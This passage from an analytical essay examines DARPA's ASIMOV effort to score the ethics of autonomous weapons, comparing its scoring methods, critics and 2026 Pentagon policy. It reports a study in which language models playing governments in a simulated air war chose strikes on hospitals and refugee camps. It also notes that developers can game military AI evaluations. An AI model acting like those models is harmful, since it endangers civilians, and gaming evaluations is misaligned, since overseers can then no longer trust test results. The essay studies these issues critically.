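The final level depends on three inputs. "Ethical difficulty" describes the mission, and "ethical capability" comes from the weapon's specifications, including records of its design and testing. The team fixes both before the simulation begins. "Ethical activity" is what the weapon does in each simulated run. Lockheed can use the capability input to assess "equitable" and "traceable", the principles that simulated attacks can hardly test. The paper gives no formula for combining the three inputs, so a reader can't tell how much good design and testing records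 could offset what the weapon does wrong in the simulation.

Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a case from Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A drone is allowed to attack enemy troops, tanks and small convoys only inside designated zones. It finds a convoy in one of these zones, with a hospital a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The drone's controller tries to attack.

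This case is closer to a real moral problem than a truck in the fog. The convoy is a lawful target, so the decision depends on the harm to everyone around it. Under Lockheed's scheme, an attack that was bound to cause excessive civilian deaths would presumably get a 0. A lawful attack that put the taxi at risk might get a 1, and a drone that waited for the convoy to drive clear might earn an A as well. But the paper doesn't score the case and reports no test results.

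### UNSW and the choice of weights

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker leads UNSW's project, a joint effort with Arizona State University. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes it as multiyear research into military ethics and autonomous technologies.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, July 2025) may be part of the same work. It deals with how to weight ethical measurements when combining them, a problem that DARPA left to the teams. All three authors are at UNSW, and their example is an autonomous weapon in a simulator. However, their acknowledgement names the Defense Department and a subcontract to UNSW, whereas UNSW holds its ASIMOV contract directly, so they may have done the work for a different program.

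Akay and colleagues assume that the problem of measuring each ethical attribute has already been solved. They compare two scenarios using synthetic scores, which they drew from a probability distribution without running a simulator. The scores cover two attributes: force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2, which is more ethically complex, averages 8 and 10. Using the weapon is more favorable in the scenario with the higher weighted total.

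The three methods derive their weights from how much each attribute varies between simulated situations.

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference between entropies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Divergence from an expert's prior | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The expert-based method reverses the ranking and favors the weapon in Scenario 2, the more ethically complex one. A less extreme weight would also reverse it, since Scenario 2 ranks higher whenever force protection gets less than about 46 percent of the weight.

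Akay and colleagues take this as a sign that human judgment is important, but their method uses the expert's judgment in a peculiar way. An attribute gets more weight the further the simulated data depart from what the expert expected. Proportionality got 93 percent of the weight because the expert's guess about how it would vary was slightly worse than the guess about force protection. If the expert had guessed the pattern for proportionality exactly, its weight would have fallen to zero and Scenario 1 would have won by 15 to 8.

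The other two methods also have problems. With only two attributes, the formula for the difference between entropies always gives equal weights, whatever the data. The entropy method conflicts with the paper's own reasoning that an attribute should count for less if it varies by similar amounts in every scenario, because the formula gives such an attribute more weight. The standard version of entropy weighting, which uses one minus the entropy, would give force protection about 38 percent of the weight, and Scenario 2 would win by roughly 9.2 to 8.2.

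A deeper problem is that variation is a poor guide to importance when judging whether a weapon is fit to use at all. Akay and colleagues write that casualties should get less weight if they stay high in every scenario. This makes sense for choosing between options, because something that is the same in all of them can't affect the choice. But constant high casualties would be the main reason to reject the weapon altogether.

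### How the scoring scales compare

The published methods would treat an unlawful attack in different ways.

| Method | Scale | Effect of an unlawful attack |
|---|---|---|
| REBAR | 0 to 100, plus a pass rate | Drops out of the score and lowers the pass rate |
| Lockheed Martin | 0, 1 or higher for each principle, plus optional letters | Sets the score to 0 |
| UNSW weighting paper | Weighted average | A large military advantage can outweigh it |

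A score of 40 in REBAR therefore has no equivalent on Lockheed's scale, and neither scale matches DARPA's own example of "Responsible ARL5". DARPA planned to merge the teams' best work into one benchmark, but whoever did so would have to decide whether good conduct elsewhere can make up for an illegal attack, a moral and legal question that more simulation wouldn't settle.

Lockheed's 0 fits the law best, because a record of careful attacks doesn't make an unlawful one legal. It also leaves the hardest judgment to the military lawyer who sets the minimum. That may be appropriate, but it means the lawyer does much of the measuring.

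### What outsiders can check

DARPA promised that the work would be public and that the eventual tools would be open to the world, though its solicitation had warned that teams would probably need permission to publish. A form that DARPA (2025) issued for such requests shows that the agency routinely reviews material for technical accuracy, security, compliance with policy and overall quality before unlimited release. Both the REBAR and Lockheed papers carry a statement of approval for public release. The UNSW paper has no such statement, perhaps because it was exempt as fundamental research or because it is not ASIMOV work.

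No team seems to have released its benchmark software or scenarios. The REBAR paper shows part of its decomposition but doesn't list all 135 observables, and Falcon is a commercial product. Other researchers can check REBAR's arithmetic, but they can't rerun the drone test or try the benchmark on their own drones.

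## Can the ethics of a weapon be measured, and who should measure it?

ASIMOV has had little public discussion. Most coverage came from trade publications around the time of the contract awards and mainly restated DARPA's description of the program. In a November 2024 commentary, Military & Aerospace Electronics asked where in the chain of command human reasoning ends and computers take over, but its only verdict on ASIMOV was "it's a start". The main critical account is a New Republic article from around the start of 2025. Its reporter spoke to philosophers who had bid for the work, a scientist at RTX and an arms control campaigner, all of whom were glad that the military was at least thinking about the question. The article gives each of their objections only a few sentences, and most need more explanation before anyone can assess them.

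### Can ethics be scored?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". He said an AI can practice a task billions of times, but people develop moral character over a lifetime, by sometimes deciding badly and learning from it.

Asaro is probably right about how people become good, but that doesn't rule out scoring what a machine does. A driving examiner can fail someone for running a red light without knowing how they learned to drive. His objection is stronger when applied to the correct answers a machine is scored against, because in the hardest cases people can find those answers only through the kind of judgment he describes.

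How well a weapon's ethics can be measured depends a lot on what the score covers. A tester can check whether a weapon obeys stated rules, such as staying inside its zone and sparing every site on the no-strike list, and two competent testers will nearly always agree on the result. Moral judgment is needed when rules conflict or need interpreting, as with proportionality. Kitware's useful finding that its drone might mark targets near bystanders concerned compliance with a rule. The UNSW paper had to weigh military advantage against proportionality, and changing the weights reversed its ranking. A compliance score seems achievable, but calling it "ethical readiness" would lead buyers to think it measured more than it did.

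The New Republic also asked how a machine with no capacity for doubt could be ethical. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, answered that doubt in a machine is more like probability. She said the software would first have to recognize that it could have done something else, and could then consider whether it should, but that the amount of computation grows very quickly. Her answer works well for doubt about facts. A drone that is 60 percent sure it has found a missile launcher should behave differently from one that is 99 percent sure, and a tester can check that it does. But a commander can know every fact about a scene and still not know whether destroying a radar is worth three lives. Programmers could also assign probabilities to moral views, but they would need a source for those numbers other than sensor data.

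The article suggests that a weapon with a conscience would stop obeying orders, and in a limited way DARPA wants it to. A drone that calls off its attack because of a clinic is disobeying its orders, but it does so for reasons that somebody listed beforehand, so it is again complying rather than acting from conscience.

Rebecca Crootof defends the program on the grounds that it would help to know whether a computer can capture ethics. Her defense holds despite these objections, but it depends on DARPA publishing the failures. If a team found that no set of weights satisfied both its lawyers and its commanders, and the paper never came out, the next group of researchers would have to repeat the work to learn the same thing.

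Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the UNSW team, favors judging particular systems over debating autonomous weapons in general. That category includes both a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts for people in a city, and an argument about both is unlikely to settle much about either. Testing suits Baker's approach, but it doesn't address the objection that a machine should never choose whom to kill, however well it chooses.

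### What one independent test could count

A test outside ASIMOV gives a good idea of where counting works. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, had three language models play out an air war. In each simulation, six copies of one model each governed an anonymous country for 14 turns. On every turn, each copy chose up to three actions from a menu of 30 that ran from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power plants, which serve both civilians and the military. Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

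| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 66.7% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 16.7% | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes.

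Drinkall calls the models' behavior concerning and unpredictable, but a rough calculation makes it look somewhat better. Six copies with up to three choices on each of 14 turns could make 252 choices per simulation, and a sixth of the options were strikes on civilian targets. If the models had used every choice and picked at random, they would have hit about 42 civilian targets per simulation. They hit between one and four, so they clearly avoided such targets, though nowhere near reliably enough for a force that has to obey the law. Drinkall had no human comparison, so it is unknown how human officers would have done. Half the options were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. All three models are also well behind current ones, and they were playing governments, not steering weapons.

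A strike on a refugee camp is about as clear a breach of humanitarian law as a tester could count. Even so, a count of strikes on civilian targets depends partly on the labels. The menu classes a commercial airport as civilian, but an airport can become a lawful target if the enemy's air force operates from it.

The far more common dual-use strikes are harder to judge. Drinkall counts them without calling them unlawful, because that would depend on the military advantage of each strike, which the simulation doesn't estimate. It does estimate civilian harm, using a fixed casualty figure for each type of target, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5 and a hospital as 210, regardless of the time of day or whether anyone gave a warning. On this measure, the average harm per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A benchmark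 of separate decisions would miss this increase. But nobody could tell from these figures whether a particular strike on a bridge was proportionate.

### Arms makers as examiners

Drinkall works at a university and tested models open to the public, whereas ASIMOV pays weapons manufacturers to help define the test for weapons. A philosopher from a rejected team mocked DARPA for giving Raytheon a huge grant to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. "Frankly, it's kind of an Onion headline," the philosopher told The New Republic, referring to the satirical newspaper.

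That exaggerates RTX's part. Its contract is the smallest of the seven, at less than 3 percent of the total. The concern is still fair, because Lockheed Martin and Saab also make weapons, and the three companies together hold a little under a third of the money.

A company could benefit without cheating, because it knows what its own products do well and could sincerely propose measurements that reward those things. A maker of excellent seekers might give a lot of weight to target identification. A company whose software has separate modules might define test ports that a rival's single neural network can't provide. Companies in ASIMOV help decide what counts as evidence, whereas drug companies, which also test their own products, have to meet a regulator's standard for showing that a drug works.

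There are several checks on manufacturers' influence over the benchmarks. DARPA's government team grades the benchmarks, UNSW leads one of the teams, and academics work with Lockheed and Saab, though they are only a partial check because the companies hold those contracts. DARPA also divided the money into small awards, which limits how much any one manufacturer can shape the results. A simple explanation for the small awards is that DARPA wanted competing attempts to compare, though The New Republic took them as a hint that the agency's leaders expect a dead end. The government team isn't neutral, since it belongs to the department that wants the weapons, but its members have good reason to care whether the weapons work as promised.

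Asaro was less troubled than the rejected philosopher. When the reporter asked whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway." Engineers already decide how certain a target identification must be before a missile attacks, and they write those decisions into code that hardly anyone outside the company reads. A benchmark would at least document some of these decisions, but it could also turn a choice that suited one manufacturer into the standard for everyone's weapons.

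Outside auditors would be a stronger safeguard. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that developers can game current evaluations of military AI, and proposes adversarial audits with undisclosed benchmarks, along with a NATO evaluation standard. ASIMOV's successors could reconcile secret benchmarks with DARPA's promise of open tools by publishing the method and sample scenarios but withholding the scenarios used for grading, much as examination boards publish the syllabus and some old papers but keep the next paper secret. A NATO standard would bring in lawyers from other countries, which should help in deciding which answers count as correct, although those countries are also buying autonomous weapons and may not be impartial.

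### What a good score could be used for

Even an accurate score could do harm if people misuse it. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who applied for the contract, told The New Republic he was frightened that soldiers would say, "Well, I killed this guy because the computer told me to." He was talking about armies treating a computer's output as evidence, not about benchmarks, but a benchmark could make the excuse more persuasive because the soldier could add that the computer had been certified.

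*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) gives the standard reply. Commanders remain responsible because the law requires them to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, and an audit trail "provides the evidence required to hold them to account". On this view, a simple, predictable weapon may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. Test results could make accountability clearer. If a drone had passed its tests in open country and a commander sent it into a town, investigators would have a written record of the warning the commander received. If the commander had kept to the tested conditions and the drone killed a family anyway, the score would be a reasonable defense, and more of the blame would fall on whoever designed the test. That isn't obviously wrong, but it only works if somebody investigates and the record names the people who made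 those choices.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes a broader criticism in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*. Schwarz (2026) writes that efforts to build responsibility into military AI largely amount to legal compliance, and that "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force answer to those it affects and see them as humans, not data points. A label such as "responsible AI" therefore risks "hollowing out what it means to think ethically" about these weapons. Schwarz (2025) also argued, in *On the new demise of ethics*, that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" from a military environment saturated with AI.

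The essay's criticism applies to ASIMOV even if ASIMOV wasn't its target. DARPA left out any ethical standard that can't be listed. Lockheed tried to go further with its letters for conduct beyond the law, but those are also items on a list. Schwarz would rather ask whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, and no simulated attack can answer that. Her argument shows that a compliance test is insufficient, but not that armies would be better off without one. An army that plans to buy autonomous weapons anyway does less harm if it can identify the ones that fire at ambulances.

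On the other side, Ronald Arkin, who works on Lockheed's team, has argued for years that machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or anger, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. An unnamed applicant told The New Republic that in theory an AI could be far better than people at strictly following the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a 2018 US government paper argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

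If Arkin is right, refusing to use such weapons would lead to more deaths, and a good benchmark would be the way to find out. His claim compares machines with people, so testing it requires both to face the same scenarios. Neither Drinkall's study nor the published REBAR test did that. The comparison would also have to cover more than a single attack. If a weapon halved the civilian harm per strike and commanders responded by ordering three times as many strikes, total harm would rise by half. Arkin's argument and Schwarz's roughly meet on this point, and a readiness level for the weapon would not measure that effect.

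### Does the Pentagon still have a use for the benchmark?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as the Congressional Research Service described it in March 2026, required realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, at least on paper. A weapon that couldn't stay within its commander's intentions had to stop the engagement or request operator input. If machine learning changed how a system operated, the system had to be tested again. Its use of AI also had to be consistent with the Department's ethical principles, which is the requirement ASIMOV tries to make measurable. The director of operational testing had a seat on the working group that advises the senior officials who approve these weapons.

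The deputy secretary could waive that senior review for urgent military need, although Congress has since required the Department to report any waiver. It is hard to establish how often the review takes place. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the Department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

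In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Public sources do not make clear whether the Department has issued the update. The law requires the Department to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, so members of Congress may know more than the public does.

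The memorandum would help a benchmark in one respect, since it gave the Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing national security AI and called for an AI test range. But it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and lawful. Of the five ethical principles, "reliable" and "governable" have close counterparts among these requirements, while "equitable" and "traceable" do not. The memorandum never uses the words "ethics" or "ethical". The White House also told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a slow test could easily look like one.

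Senator Gallego (2026) raised that concern in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. He asked what would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if the new directive shortened testing, and whether the Department's autonomous warfare group had anyone dedicated to analyzing civilian harm. He also pointed out that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident to get an ally to close its bases to US forces. DARPA wanted ASIMOV's second phase to include scenarios with this kind of deception.

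Policy on responsible AI has moved toward the legal minimum. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Department to require that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the dispute as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be too strong, since the dispute was about whether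 a supplier could set limits, and the testing rules were still in force. But a department that asks only that use be lawful has more use for Lockheed's 0 and 1 than for the letters, which reward doing better than the law requires.

In May 2025, Hegseth also ordered cuts to the staff who would run the benchmark. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons before the forces rely on them, was to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous staff. Automated tests could in principle make up for some of the missing people, but they would also need maintaining, and REBAR's developers found that setting one up takes a lot of expert work.

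The number of weapons to test is likely to grow. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and at scale. A simulator that scores thousands of engagements overnight would suit its need for speed, but would also make it tempting to skip the field trials.
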